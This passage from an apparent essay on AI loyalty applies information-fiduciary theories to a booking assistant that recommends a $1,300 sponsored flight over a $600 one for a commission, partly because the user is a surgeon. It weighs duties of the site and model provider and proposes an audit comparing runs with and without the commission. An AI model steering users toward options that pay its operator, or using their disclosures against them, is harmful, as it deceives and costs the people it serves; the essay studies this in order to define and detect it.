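Under Richards and Hartzog's version, this would be a clear breach. The assistant's preference for the expensive flight doesn't serve her interests, and if it recommended that flight because surgeons can afford it, it also used what she revealed against her. It is no defence that she wouldn't miss the $700. The assistant could recommend the expensive flight if it were direct and the cheap one had two stops, provided it would have done so without the commission.

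Balkin's version leaves more room for argument. The site could probably show the sponsored flight, clearly labelled, beside the cheaper one, because people expect some advertising. Presenting the sponsored flight as the best choice for her would be much harder to defend.

A booking site could reasonably argue that it owes a customer a narrower duty, perhaps only to avoid misleading her and to keep her occupation out of the recommendation. It is only a shop, nobody expects a shop assistant to act like a lawyer, and she told the site very little about herself. That argument wouldn't excuse a general assistant that had read her email for a year before booking the same flight.

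The duty would also need to apply to both the site and the model provider. The site decides whether to take the commission and what to tell the model, and the provider decides how readily the model will follow instructions that hurt users. If only the site were liable, the provider would have less reason to train the model to resist such instructions.

An auditor could check for a breach by running the same request with and without the commission. The auditor would need to remove the commission entirely, because changing its size made little difference to GPT-3.5's recommendations. If the assistant recommends the $600 flight only when there is no commission, the site has been disloyal, even if everything the assistant said about the $1,300 flight was true.
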